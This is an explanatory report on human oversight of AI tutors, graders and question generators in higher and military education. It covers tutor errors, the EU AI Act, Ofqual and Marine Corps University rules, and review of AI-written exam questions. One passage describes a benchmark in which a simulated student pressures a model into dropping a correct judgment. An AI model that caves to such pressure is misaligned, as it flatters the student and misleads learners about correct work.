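# Human oversight of AI tutoring systems in higher and military education

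## AI tutors, their errors and the points at which a person can check

An AI tutor is software built on a large language model that explains material to students in a course, questions them or gives them feedback. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies by predicting likely next words. Colleges also use these models outside conversation. Lecturers have them draft worksheets and quizzes before a term starts, and markers have them draft comments and grades on submitted work. Human oversight here means that a member of staff can correct, stop or withdraw what the software produces. Writers on education often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". The concept is old, and Sturgill (2026) notes in *The Human in the Loop* that it has several applications, including the design of automated systems.

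Universities mostly teach civilians for degrees. Service academies, such as the United States Naval Academy, are undergraduate colleges whose graduates become officers, and a first-year physics class there looks much like one at a university. Staff colleges teach mid-career officers, and war colleges teach more senior ones. The courses that officers and other service members take at these and similar schools during their careers are called professional military education. Technical training schools teach a particular job. Tutoring software for such jobs is older than language models. *The Andes Physics Tutoring System* (VanLehn, Lynch and colleagues, 2005) mentions programs for radar controllers and aircraft maintenance teams. The designers of those programs worked with subject-matter experts, the people qualified to say whether content in a given field is correct. An instructional designer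 plans how a course teaches, including its objectives, sequence and exercises. A university lecturer often fills both roles.

### From a student's question to a reply

*Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a tutor built at Johannes Kepler University Linz for business students learning to program in Python. A student types a question into a web page that also holds the exercise and a code editor. The page sends the question to a server, together with the exercise and the student's current code if that setting is on. The server adds an identifier that links the question to earlier turns of the conversation and forwards everything to a model run by OpenAI. The model also receives the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt) and passages from the course's slides, code examples and assignment descriptions. Its reply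 goes straight to the student's screen.

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies a model with passages from chosen documents so that it can base its answer on them. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026), a study of a course tutor in higher education, describes how the search works. The software converts the student's question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. It then compares this embedding with those of chunks of course material and keeps the seven closest chunks. Because a follow-up such as "Can you explain more?" names no concept, searching with it would find nothing useful, so the software first rewrites it using the earlier conversation. The rewritten question is used only for the search. The model then receives the instructions, the student's original wording, the seven chunks and the relevant history as one text.

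The instructions are ordinary sentences. *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025) prints a set that begins by giving the model the role of "a friendly and supportive teaching assistant" for a named course. The instructions used in Linz were stricter. They told the model to explain only what the course covers, refuse questions from outside it, and give hints instead of complete solutions. The instructions and the passages returned by the search are part of the text that the model continues. They make a suitable reply more likely but do not guarantee one. The search can also return the wrong passage, or the model can misinterpret a relevant one.

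### Why staff cannot check every reply in advance

Developers of earlier tutors could check a great deal before any student logged in, because they wrote the subject knowledge, teaching moves and feedback rules by hand. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) recall in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that this work was slow and expensive. Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande describe two ways to do it. Either a human author enters every acceptable solution to every problem, or a developer enters an algorithm that generates or recognises solutions. In *Cognitive Tutors*, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) review one large family of tutors based on models of how students solve problems in algebra, geometry and the programming language LISP. Another rule-based tutor, Andes, coached students on physics homework at the Naval Academy.

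One simple problem from Andes serves as the example from here on. A 2,000 kg car is in neutral at the top of a 20-metre driveway that slopes at 20 degrees when its brake slips. The student must find the car's speed at the bottom, ignoring friction. The component of the car's weight along the slope is the weight times sin 20°, so the acceleration is 9.8 × 0.342, or about 3.35 metres per second squared. The speed squared is twice the acceleration times the distance, so the speed is about 11.6 metres per second. In VanLehn and colleagues' example, a student writes cos 20° instead of sin 20°, which would lead to a final speed of 19.2 metres per second.

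When a student made a trigonometry error in an equation, Andes turned the equation red. If the student asked for help, it offered "Check your trigonometry", then a general formula for the component of a vector along an axis, and finally the correction itself. People had settled these responses before release. The software computed every solution its physics rules allowed for each problem, and instructors checked that it recognised all the correct derivations and gave appropriate hints. Where it fell short, a full-time specialist revised the rules and the instructors checked again. Whenever he changed any of the 550 rules, the software solved all 356 problems again and compared the new results with the old ones to reveal any unintended effects.

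A hint can be correct physics and still be wrong for the student who gets it. VanLehn and colleagues randomly chose 40 moments when students had asked the first version of Andes what to do next, and had three physics instructors write the hints they would have given. The instructors agreed with one another in 21 cases. Andes's hint matched theirs in 3 of those 21, and the team redesigned that kind of help.

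Staff cannot check every reply an AI tutor might give in advance. The reply depends on how the student phrases the question, what came earlier in the conversation and which passages the search returns, and most systems also choose words partly at random. In a mock statistics exam at LMU Munich, students who had all answered the same multiple-choice question correctly received noticeably different explanations (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025, *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*). Staff should put a few hundred trial questions to a tutor before term, but the results only estimate how often it fails and cannot establish that any particular reply will be correct.

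Software can check parts of an answer. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a tutor for mathematical proofs that passes the reasoning to a theorem prover, a program that verifies each formal step. The tutor in *DICE* (2026) uses a separate verifier only to decide whether to accept a student's response as correct and move on. That verifier also works by prediction and can be wrong. Neither tool determines whether a free-form explanation is clear or suited to the course.

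### What goes wrong

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. The model in the Munich exam was GPT-4, long since superseded, and it was given the task, the marking guidelines and the correct solution. About 7 per cent of its 2,389 comments still contained an error. One comment on a table of dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fish. A checking scheme in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) separates details invented in the student's work, details invented in the task, and incorrect feedback. In the car question, examples would be an equation the student never wrote, a coefficient of friction that the question does not contain, and a claim that a heavier car arrives faster (the mass cancels out).

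AI tutors can mark correct work as wrong and accept work that is incorrect. Ten Munich students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income was associated with 0.3021 euros more in holiday spending. The feedback marked them wrong and gave the right figure as 30 cents, very likely because the model solution was in cents. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), an AI tutor accepted a computer science student's description of a piece of code that had its effect backwards, and the student realised this only on seeing the model answers. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. *DICE* points out that a tutor can keep its rate of false acceptance low by rarely accepting any answer, but it will then keep questioning students who are already right.

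Students can also pressure an AI tutor to abandon a correct judgment. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test of models in statics (the study of forces in structures at rest), includes a simulated student who hands in correct work and insists that it is wrong. A model fails this part of the test if it gives in to the student or if it doubts all correct work, and the score does not show which of the two happened.

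A tutor that gives away the answer has failed even if everything it says is true. Adak and colleagues note that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, whereas a good tutor often withholds it. A student who asks what is wrong with their working and receives a complete solution learns little. The tutor's instructions make a large difference. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) compared three versions of a chemistry tutor at points where students were stuck. The baseline gave direct answers in 50.7 per cent of its replies, a version with a detailed teaching protocol did so in 19.3 per cent, and a version banned from giving direct answers never did. The drawback of the ban was that the tutor met every difficulty with another question. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), which sets out eight criteria for judging replies in a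 programming course, scores revealing the answer separately from finding the mistake.

Some explanations are correct but do not fit the course. The Munich lecturers had taught two ways of computing the chi-squared statistic, a measure of association between two variables, and recommended the shorter one. In 14 comments, the model gave the shorter formula but explained the longer method. The car problem can also be solved correctly in two ways, using Newton's second law or conservation of energy, but the energy solution does not help a class that has not yet covered energy. An outside physicist would approve that solution, and only someone who knows the course would object, which is one reason a subject-matter expert's approval may not be enough.

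The last kind of error comes from the documents. A search finds whatever is in the collection, including last year's problem sheet if nobody removed it. A similar problem on a smaller scale was the most common fault in Munich, where the model relied in 34 comments on a table from earlier in the exam that a later exercise had replaced. In a military course, a superseded manual could produce a fluent and well-referenced wrong answer, and the search should not return documents that students are not cleared to read, even accurate ones. Citations help a checker see where a passage came from, but they do not show whether it is still in force. *BLADE* (2026) describes a tutor that cites textbook excerpts and the relevant minute of a recorded lecture, and the University of Lethbridge system in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) limits its citations to the course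 that the student has selected.

Students can report only the errors they notice, which limits how far a college can rely on them. Herklotz and colleagues distinguish mistakes that most students would notice and find irritating, such as the dispute over cents, from smoothly worded false explanations that students absorb without noticing. A student who has just written cos 20° and is wrongly told that the equation is right has little reason to object.

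### Where a person can step in

When a person can check an AI tutor's output depends on what the software is producing. A person can check prepared material, such as worksheets, quizzes and case studies, before any student sees it, and one text serves a whole class. A live reply goes to one student who is waiting for it. Feedback and grades on submitted work can usually wait a day or a week, but some feedback comes before students submit anything. *aiPlato* (2026) describes a system at the University of Texas at Arlington that comments on physics homework step by step while students are still solving it.

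In review before release, a person checks prepared material once, before any student receives it, so a correction or a missed error affects every student. Suppose a model drafts a worksheet with the car problem and a worked solution, and a lecturer solves the problem independently and compares the solutions. If the draft gives the distance as 200 metres instead of 20, the car reaches the garage at 36.6 metres per second, over 130 kilometres an hour, and the lecturer should suspect an error. People also miss errors like this. The published article on Andes gives the distance as 200 m in one list and 20.0 m in a later passage. What appears to be the same problem, posted on a physics forum by Renee8 in *how fast will the car hit the garage door*, has a 20-metre driveway.

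When AI-drafted replies require approval, a person accepts, edits or rejects each one before the student sees it. For example, a student submits an equation containing a cosine and asks whether it is right, and the model drafts a reply saying that it is. The student waits while a teaching assistant reads the question and the draft, rejects the draft and writes a hint about the trigonometry instead.

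Two measures describe such reviewing. The acceptance rate is the share of drafts that reviewers pass without changes or, where a study says so, with few changes. The detection rate is the share of errors in the reviewed outputs that reviewers notice. The two are easy to confuse. If ten of 100 drafts contain one error each, and a reviewer corrects six of them and passes everything else, the acceptance rate is 94 per cent and the detection rate is 60 per cent. A high acceptance rate may reflect good drafts or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

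In direct tutoring with monitoring, the AI answers students at once, while staff set its limits beforehand and read records afterwards. The Linz tutor worked this way. Its 39 study participants could ask it anything about the course for four weeks, and Groher and colleagues analysed the logged questions later. Under this arrangement, the tutor wrongly confirms the work of the student with the cosine late in the evening, and the student hands in 19.2 metres per second the next morning. A lecturer may find the exchange a week later, if it is among those she reads. She can then tighten the instructions and write to the student, but the student has already relied on the wrong reply.

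In the remaining form of oversight, the model drafts a mark and comments, and an examiner decides the grade. Suppose the car problem carries five marks and a script's derivation is sound except for the cosine slip, but the model's draft mark is zero because the final number is wrong. Physics markers usually give more weight to a well-structured derivation than to the right answer, so an examiner who opens the script would probably award three or four. Sturgill asks that instructors at minimum know the assessment well enough to explain a score to the student, which an examiner who had read only the model's comments could not do for this script.

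## Who is required to check: laws, regulators and college rules

An examiner who reads the car-problem script can correct the model's draft mark of zero. Whether anyone can require her to read it depends on the country, the purpose of the software and the college's rules. The European Union's AI Act, a detailed law passed in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of each use and requires human oversight for uses it classifies as high-risk.

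Those duties do not yet apply to education. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Any organisation that uses AI at work, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who operate the systems. The amendment weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

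### Which educational uses count as high-risk

The Act lists four high-risk uses of AI in education: deciding admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person will receive or can enter, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests (reproduced in Limante, 2026, *AI in Education*). The list covers institutions at all levels, including universities, but tutoring as such is not on it.

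The entry on learning outcomes matters most for tutors, because it includes cases where the outcomes "steer the learning process". Read literally, that could cover a good deal of tutoring, including the tutor in *DICE*, which moves on only when it accepts the student's response. The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* suggest a narrower reading, in which the classification depends on whether the output is used for grades. A pronunciation tool is not high-risk if only students use its feedback. A learning companion that adapts pace and materials for students with dyslexia or ADHD is not high-risk either, because nobody uses its output to determine grades. A "personalised learning assistant" that writes a report on each unit is high-risk, because teachers draw on the reports when they set final grades. On this reading, a tutor like the one in *DICE* is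 not high-risk unless its records are used for grading.

A court could read the entry more broadly. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

An AI grading system is high-risk under the EU AI Act even if it only proposes marks and a person decides the final grade. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal briefing on the draft guidelines, explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Oversight by an examiner is one of the conditions for using the system lawfully.

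The Act exempts systems that play a minor part in an assessment, provided they do not profile people. The Commission's examples include a tool that checks a teacher's finished exam paper for ambiguous wording, a calculator that averages existing grades, and a tool that compares an instructor's marks with her earlier pattern and flags anomalies for a person to investigate. A college may therefore qualify for the exemption if the examiner marks first and software then looks for anomalies, but it will not qualify if the model proposes the marks and the examiner confirms them. A tool that marked each script afresh and suggested a different grade would probably be high-risk even if it ran after the examiner had marked.

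### What the Act asks of a college

The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A university that buys a grading tool is a deployer, and the duties fall on the university, not on the individual lecturer.

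The human oversight rules are in *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes in its amended form. Most of them concern design. The provider must supply a system that lets overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the college's own duties. The college must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the car problem, that means someone who can mark mechanics and is free to overrule the model. A teaching assistant who needs the course leader's permission to change a proposed mark lacks the authority, and an examiner with no time to open the scripts arguably lacks the support.

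The college must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If appeals can arrive later than that, the college has good reason to keep the logs longer. It must tell students that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant. The Act defines input data broadly enough to include a marking guide, so the college would share responsibility with the provider for a guide with the wrong units.

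Neither article requires the overseer to read every mark, or any set share of them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. For grading, the law requires only that oversight suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Any exact procedure would have to come from the provider's instructions for use or from the college, which Article 26 leaves free to organise its own staff. A college should read those instructions before it buys, because they could require double marking of a sample or merely advise that a teacher look at the results.

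A college can also take on the provider's duties without developing an AI system itself. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that this can happen when an organisation puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use. A provider must manage risks, write technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the Act, declare that it does, and register it in an EU database. A lecturer who pastes exam scripts into an ordinary chatbot and asks for marks could therefore leave the university with these duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original supplier must help the new provider unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

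Systems already in service before 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. Language-model tools may not stay exempt for long because their suppliers often replace the underlying model, though it is debatable whether a new model counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so state universities will need to establish whether they count as public authorities.

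### An explaining tutor, a grader and a military academy

Suppose the tutor at Linz taught mechanics and wrongly told a student that cos 20° was right. The tutor only explains, so on the Commission's reading the oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26 would not apply, and nobody would have a duty under them to read the logs and find the mistake. The university would still have to support its staff's AI literacy, and the Act has separate transparency rules for systems that generate text. If the lecturer began to use the logs to award marks for progress, the tutor would become high-risk. The university would then probably be its provider as well as its deployer, because it built and runs the system.

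An AI grader that proposes a zero for the car problem is high-risk from its first day of use. From December 2027, the college must tell the student that it uses the grader, and an examiner with the competence and authority to change the zero must oversee it. The examiner does not have to open this student's script unless the provider's instructions or the college's rules require it.

At a military academy, whether the Act applies depends on what the system is for. The Act does not apply where an organisation supplies or uses a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that the organisation may be public or private. A tool that teaches and grades operational planning for a European staff college would fall outside the Act even if a private company ran it.

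The Act does not settle whether its military exemption covers first-year physics at a European academy. The academy could argue that all officer training serves a military purpose. A cadet who failed the course could reply that it also counts towards a degree that civilian employers recognise, so its purpose is not exclusively military. An academy would therefore be prudent to plan for Articles 14 and 26 wherever AI-proposed marks count towards such a degree. The Act covers deployers outside the Union, such as the US Naval Academy and other American colleges, only if the system's output is used inside it.

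### Ofqual's rule on marking

England has a narrower rule. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications there, holds that AI alone may not determine a candidate's mark. Ofqual regulates GCSEs and A levels, which are school-level exams, and many vocational and technical qualifications, but not university degrees. Its position therefore concerns a college only where the college teaches a regulated qualification, and the organisation that awards the qualification has to comply.

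Ofqual's position on who decides a mark goes further than Article 14, under which a system could issue marks automatically as long as a competent person was able to intervene. Ofqual rules that out, but this does not ensure that the human part of the decision is substantial. An examiner who confirms 200 proposed marks in an hour takes part in every decision, yet she spends an average of 18 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to follow a derivation.

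### Marine Corps University's policy

American military colleges follow the rules of their own service. Marine Corps University's president signed *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Policy Letter 1-26) on 1 June 2026. It replaces a letter of October 2023 and applies to students, faculty and staff. The university wants wide adoption and will accept "calculated risks" to get it. Students may use generative AI by default. An instructor who wants to limit or forbid it in an assignment must explain in writing which core intellectual or warfighting skill the restriction protects. Instructors may also restrict it in examinations and other graded work meant to measure a student's own knowledge.

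Users are responsible for the AI tool's output and must evaluate it for accuracy, quality and relevance. Staff must verify all AI-generated content against institutional and service-level doctrine and policy. AI must never be the only source of truth for an administrative decision.

The strictest check in the letter, the instruction to verify against doctrine, appears in the paragraph on staff and their administrative work. In a separate paragraph, faculty are asked to model critical and responsible use when they develop course content, design assignments and give feedback. They also have the general duty to evaluate outputs, but no specific instruction to compare a drafted handout with the current manual. This omission is surprising, given the damage that a superseded manual could do in a military course.

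The letter does not name a second reviewer, a share of outputs to sample or an error rate at which use must stop. Faculty at the university's communication skills centre can advise colleagues, but nobody has to consult them, and the provost's periodic review covers the policy itself. Other parts are much more precise. A table lists which library materials people may use with AI systems and on what conditions, and the security rules specify what people may enter into the Department of War's own AI platform. The paragraph on violations covers plagiarism, undisclosed use, fabricated data and similar matters, but does not mention an instructor who carelessly passes on a false explanation. A letter of this kind can reasonably leave detail to the individual schools, but the schools then have to supply it.

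### What one developer requires

AI developers also make their customers responsible for checking output. Sturgill quotes Anthropic's usage policy for its Claude models. When a customer uses them for advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affect people, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before it is finalized or shared, and the customer is responsible for its accuracy.

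This requirement is closer to a checking procedure than Marine Corps University's general duty, because it specifies who reviews and when. In the car problem, a physics teacher would have to review the proposed zero before the student received it. With a live tutor, someone would have to approve each reply before it was sent. But by Sturgill's account, the policy treats standardised testing, certification exams and accreditation as high-risk academic uses, but not classroom instruction. An end-of-term physics exam would therefore be high-risk under the EU Act but apparently not under Anthropic's terms. A usage policy is also an arrangement between the developer and its customer, so a student who received an unreviewed mark probably could not enforce it.

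### Whether "the user is responsible" is a procedure

Suppose two lecturers each have a model draft the worksheet that gives the driveway as 200 metres long. One solves every problem herself before looking at the model's solutions. The other reads the sheet through once and finds it clear. Under a rule like Marine Corps University's, both are responsible for the result, and both could say they had evaluated it. Their dean can ask for an explanation once somebody finds the error, but the rule gives the dean no way to find out earlier which lecturer solved the problems.

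There is a reasonable case for relying on lecturers' personal responsibility alone. Lecturers have long answered for their own handouts without a second reader, and a single rule for every use would require too much checking of practice quizzes and too little of final exams. But writing a worked solution forces a lecturer to work through the physics, while a lecturer given a finished draft can skip that step and still have something that looks complete. Personal responsibility also works as an incentive only if mistakes are traced back to the person who made them, and students often do not notice a fluent false explanation.

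The lack of a required sample size or error limit also matters. Suppose an AI tutor gives 400 replies in a week and 16 are wrong. A lecturer who reads 20 at random has a 43 per cent chance of seeing none of the wrong ones, while for a lecturer who reads 100 the chance is below 1 per cent. Both could say that they monitor the tutor, but without an error limit neither would know how many wrong replies should make her switch it off.

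The rule that users check AI output fails most clearly when an AI tutor answers students immediately, because the student is then the one who has to check. Marine Corps University expects students to learn to judge whether AI output is accurate. That is a fair expectation of a major using a model to tighten a paper on a subject he knows, but it does not protect a first-year student who asked about the cosine because she could not tell whether it was right.

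Someone on the teaching side has to answer for an AI tutor's replies. Bond and Sheba (2026), in *Who should decide what AI does in the lecture hall?*, argue that choosing the next question, giving a hint and holding back an answer are teaching decisions, and that a university that leaves them to a supplier gives up control over how its students are taught. They have an interest in the argument, since they write about a tutor that City St George's, University of London, built for itself. A college that buys its tutor can keep much the same control if its lecturers can change the instructions and read the logs. In either case, the college should name one person for each course who approves the tutor's limits and has the authority to switch it off. Usually that should be the lecturer, who knows what the class has covered.

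## Reviewing teaching material before students receive it

Colleges can hold back lecture notes, worksheets and exam questions until specific people have made specific checks. Norman and Lacy (2025), in *Policy Considerations for Mitigating Risks Associated with Developing Training Using Generative AI*, recommend a full chain of such checks for military courseware, from the choice of source documents to a recorded signature. The paper was written for I/ITSEC, an American conference on military training and simulation. Both authors work for Soar Technology, which makes an AI tool for writing courseware. They did not test the chain, so their paper explains what a thorough review involves but is not evidence that it works.

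Universities are discussing shorter review processes. EDUCAUSE's *Human-in-the-Loop AI* (2026), a conference session planned for 15 October, presents a three-stage workflow for course design in which AI drafts the structure and activities and people then review them.

### One exam question, from source to signature

Suppose a lecturer needs a multiple-choice question on motion down a slope for a first-year exam, and a model drafts this version of the car problem:

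> A 2,000 kg car is in neutral at the top of a 20-metre driveway that slopes at 20 degrees when its brake slips. How fast is it moving at the bottom? (A) 3.4 m/s (B) 11.6 m/s (C) 19.2 m/s (D) 19.8 m/s

The draft gives C as the correct answer and justifies it by conservation of energy, taking the drop in height as 20 × cos 20°. The drop is 20 × sin 20°, so the answer should be B. The class has also not yet covered energy, and the question does not tell students to ignore friction.

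Review starts with the sources, before any drafting. Norman and Lacy want subject-matter experts to help draw up a list of authoritative documents, which the drafting tool can use through retrieval-augmented generation. For the car question, these might be the current textbook chapter and the course's formula sheet. This list keeps out last year's problem sheet, but it does not stop the model from misusing a correct formula. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), a study of data science courses, describes a question with no correct option, even though the instructors had supplied the course materials.

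The next measure is to use prompt templates that the organisation has approved in advance. A template gives the model the context, the intended learning outcome and limits on scope, tone and format. The lecturer's template could require the question to test resolving a force along a slope, use only topics from the first four weeks and state every assumption. That would make the energy explanation and the missing friction less likely, but a model does not always follow its instructions. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a standard prompt at Dartmouth's medical centre to have GPT-4 write questions for doctors training in pathology. The prompt required four options with exactly one correct answer, but reviewers still discarded seven questions because the correct answer was missing.

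Norman and Lacy also ask staff to log every prompt and output, with the date, the model version and whether anyone changed the prompt. Someone would still have to spot the cosine in the car question, but staff could then use the log to look up what else the same model and template produced and check it for similar mistakes.

The instructional designer reads the draft first, checking that it matches a learning objective, assumes only what students have already learned and asks for the right kind of thinking, such as analysis instead of recall. The course plan shows that energy is covered two weeks after the exam, so the designer asks for an explanation based on Newton's second law. The model rewrites the explanation, but multiplies 9.8 by cos 20° to get the acceleration and arrives at 19.2 again. A designer who does not know mechanics has no reason to object, since the new explanation is clear,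 fits the course and leads to one of the four options.

The subject-matter expert then checks the physics. If she solves the problem before looking at the answer key, she gets 11.6 metres per second, changes the answer to B and adds "ignoring friction". If she reads the model's working first, she may follow it line by line and accept the cosine. Norman and Lacy require the expert's approval to be documented, but they don't require her to work out the answer independently. A college that adopts their chain should add that requirement, at least for material with calculations.

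The two reviewers may disagree. The designer might want to delete the car's mass because the solution does not need it, while the physicist might want to keep it because a good student should recognise that it is irrelevant. Norman and Lacy ask for an agreed way to settle such disputes. In a university, the course leader would usually decide.

Finally, the reviewers sign off the question, and the system records who approved it. Because people go on editing material after approval, an approval should apply to one version only, and any change to the content should send the question back to the expert. For example, if a colleague changes the slope to 25 degrees so that students cannot reuse an old answer, the correct speed becomes 12.9 metres per second, and none of the four options is right. When a military service replaces a manual, staff can use a record of which questions are based on it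 to find those they have to review again.

### Which material gets more review, and which gets less

Expert time is expensive and often scarce, so Norman and Lacy propose tiered review. Subject-matter experts concentrate on critical content, while experienced designers or quality analysts handle routine checks under the experts' oversight. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that qualified experts must validate every output meant for learners. There is also a risk that someone classes the car question as routine, the designer approves it, and the exam goes out with the wrong answer key.

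Norman and Lacy suggest prohibiting AI-generated test items and safety-critical content unless an expert has validated them. A college could extend this rule to worked solutions and leave the rewording of a course announcement to the designer. The level of review should depend on how much harm an error would do and whether a non-expert could spot it. A draft's polish is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Norman and Lacy also warn against using AI to speed up production while reducing experts' involvement, which a loose definition of routine material would make easy.

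For safety procedures, weapons systems and tactical doctrine, Norman and Lacy propose that several experts may have to agree before the material can proceed. A second expert adds more when the two tend to overlook different errors. If each independently catches 60 per cent of errors, together they catch 84 per cent, but if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Experts should record their findings before they confer, and for doctrine it would help if they came from different backgrounds. Norman and Lacy note that a model may favour one doctrinal perspective, which a reviewer who shares that perspective could easily miss.

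They also want organisations to track how often the model hallucinates, what share of drafts the experts reject and how long approval takes. These figures can reveal a bad template or a subject that the model handles poorly, but they are much less useful for judging the reviewers. A low rejection rate is as ambiguous as a high acceptance rate, the hallucination count includes only the errors that somebody noticed, and a short approval time may mean that the draft was clean or that the reviewer only skimmed it.

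### What experts reject in AI-written questions

At Dartmouth, 19 reviewers judged 260 questions for weekly teaching sessions during the 2024–25 academic year. They kept 108 unchanged (41.5 per cent), edited 86 (33.1 per cent) and discarded 66 (25.4 per cent). The person leading each week's session was usually the only reviewer of its questions.

Reviewers discarded more questions for unsuitable difficulty or focus than for factual mistakes. Of the 66 discarded questions, 28 were too easy, too hard or too obscure, and 19 had the wrong educational focus. Another 14 had technical problems, including the seven with missing answers. The discarded questions scored an average of 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would have passed most of them. The reviewers could reject them because they knew what the trainees needed. One reviewer discarded a question because newer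 guidelines had changed the recommendation, a fault that an up-to-date source list is meant to prevent.

The share of questions that experts accept also depends on the experts. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* covers 24 AI-written and 24 human-written questions on medical imaging. The experts hardly agreed on how suitable and instructive the questions were, with a correlation of 0.07 to 0.18, where 1 means complete agreement. Relying on one reviewer is nevertheless common. *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan* describes a review of 192 AI-written questions, each judged by one expert. At Dartmouth, reviewers kept 60 per cent of the molecular pathology questions unchanged and discarded 42 per cent of those in clinical microbiology. Ould Ismail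 and colleagues caution that stricter reviewers could partly explain the difference, since different people covered different fields.

At Saarland University in Germany, a panel of four experts reviewed AI-written questions for a graded exam. *Can students identify AI?* (Vogt, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote 44 family medicine questions, 43 of which went to the panel. The panel accepted 36 with limited edits and removed seven, because it had decided to exclude any question that needed substantial rewriting. Thirty appeared in the exam, which 119 students took in 2024.

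The Saarland panel also noticed a bias in some of the wrong options, which referred patients to a specialist for an abdominal ultrasound that family doctors in Germany commonly do themselves. Across a whole exam, such options teach students to underestimate their own field, though any one of them might look like an ordinary wrong option. Repetition is also hard to notice when questions are read one at a time. Someone should therefore read the complete set before an exam, even if experts have already approved every question.

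Human authors make mistakes too. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 questions by ChatGPT with 100 by a team of 26 experts, all written for an emergency medicine exam in Hong Kong. Six other specialists reviewed both sets, first independently and then together. They knew which questions came from the model, and this may have affected their judgement.

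| Fault found by the reviewers | AI-written (of 100) | Human-written (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong level for the exam | 14 | 1 |
| No correct answer, or more than one | 11 | 1 |
| Same topic as another question | 14 | 7 |
| Spelling or grammar mistake | 0 | 24 |

The difference in factual errors is too small to mean much. The larger differences matter more to a reviewer, because careless spelling is a warning sign in a colleague's draft that a model's draft lacks. The Hong Kong panel sent its comments back to ChatGPT and to the human authors, and approved both sets of questions after revision. Even so, the 24 doctors who sat both papers answered 78 per cent of the AI-written questions correctly and 69 per cent of the human-written ones. The AI-written paper was a mock exam three weeks before the real one, so the conditions were not identical, but the result suggests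 that expert approval does not establish how hard a question is.

Rejection rates vary widely between studies. In the data science courses, about two-thirds of the generated questions did not meet the instructors' aims, and instructors usually had to generate at least 15 to get five good ones. The Saarland panel removed only 16 per cent of the material it reviewed. The courses, prompts and standards differed, so a college cannot use either figure to predict how much of its own material it will reject.

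Most of this evidence also concerns older models. Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026), in *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, pooled studies published up to November 2024 and found that GPT-4's questions rated about as well as human-written ones for relevance, clarity and the quality of the wrong options. They graded the certainty of that finding as very low. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) used newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and 311 of the 378 questions they wrote reached the classroom. An instructor can leave out a good question because the lecture ran late, so this figure is not an acceptance rate. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors, but they will not necessarily do better on level and focus, the most common faults at Dartmouth, because these depend on information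 about the class that someone has to give the model.

Software can remove some bad questions before a person sees them. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) describes a process in which a second model rejects any question whose stated answer it disagrees with. In the car problem, that model would flag option C only if it avoided the same cosine slip. According to *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), a panel of models rejects about 36 per cent of draft exercises for Advanced Placement courses, which American pupils take in secondary school. Eight teachers rated 446 of the exercises that passed, judging 86.5 per cent good and 2.2 per cent factually wrong. At that rate, a 40-question exam would contain about one wrong question on average, so an expert still needs to check the questions, although the filter reduces that work.

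### Course notes that nobody had read closely

Lecture notes are harder to review than exam questions. An expert can solve the car problem in a few minutes and compare her answer with the key. Ten pages of notes have no key and may contain dozens of claims, so the reviewer has to judge each claim separately. Reviewers have even more to check when AI helps write a whole course, as with an Army elective built with CamoGPT, the US Army's own chatbot.

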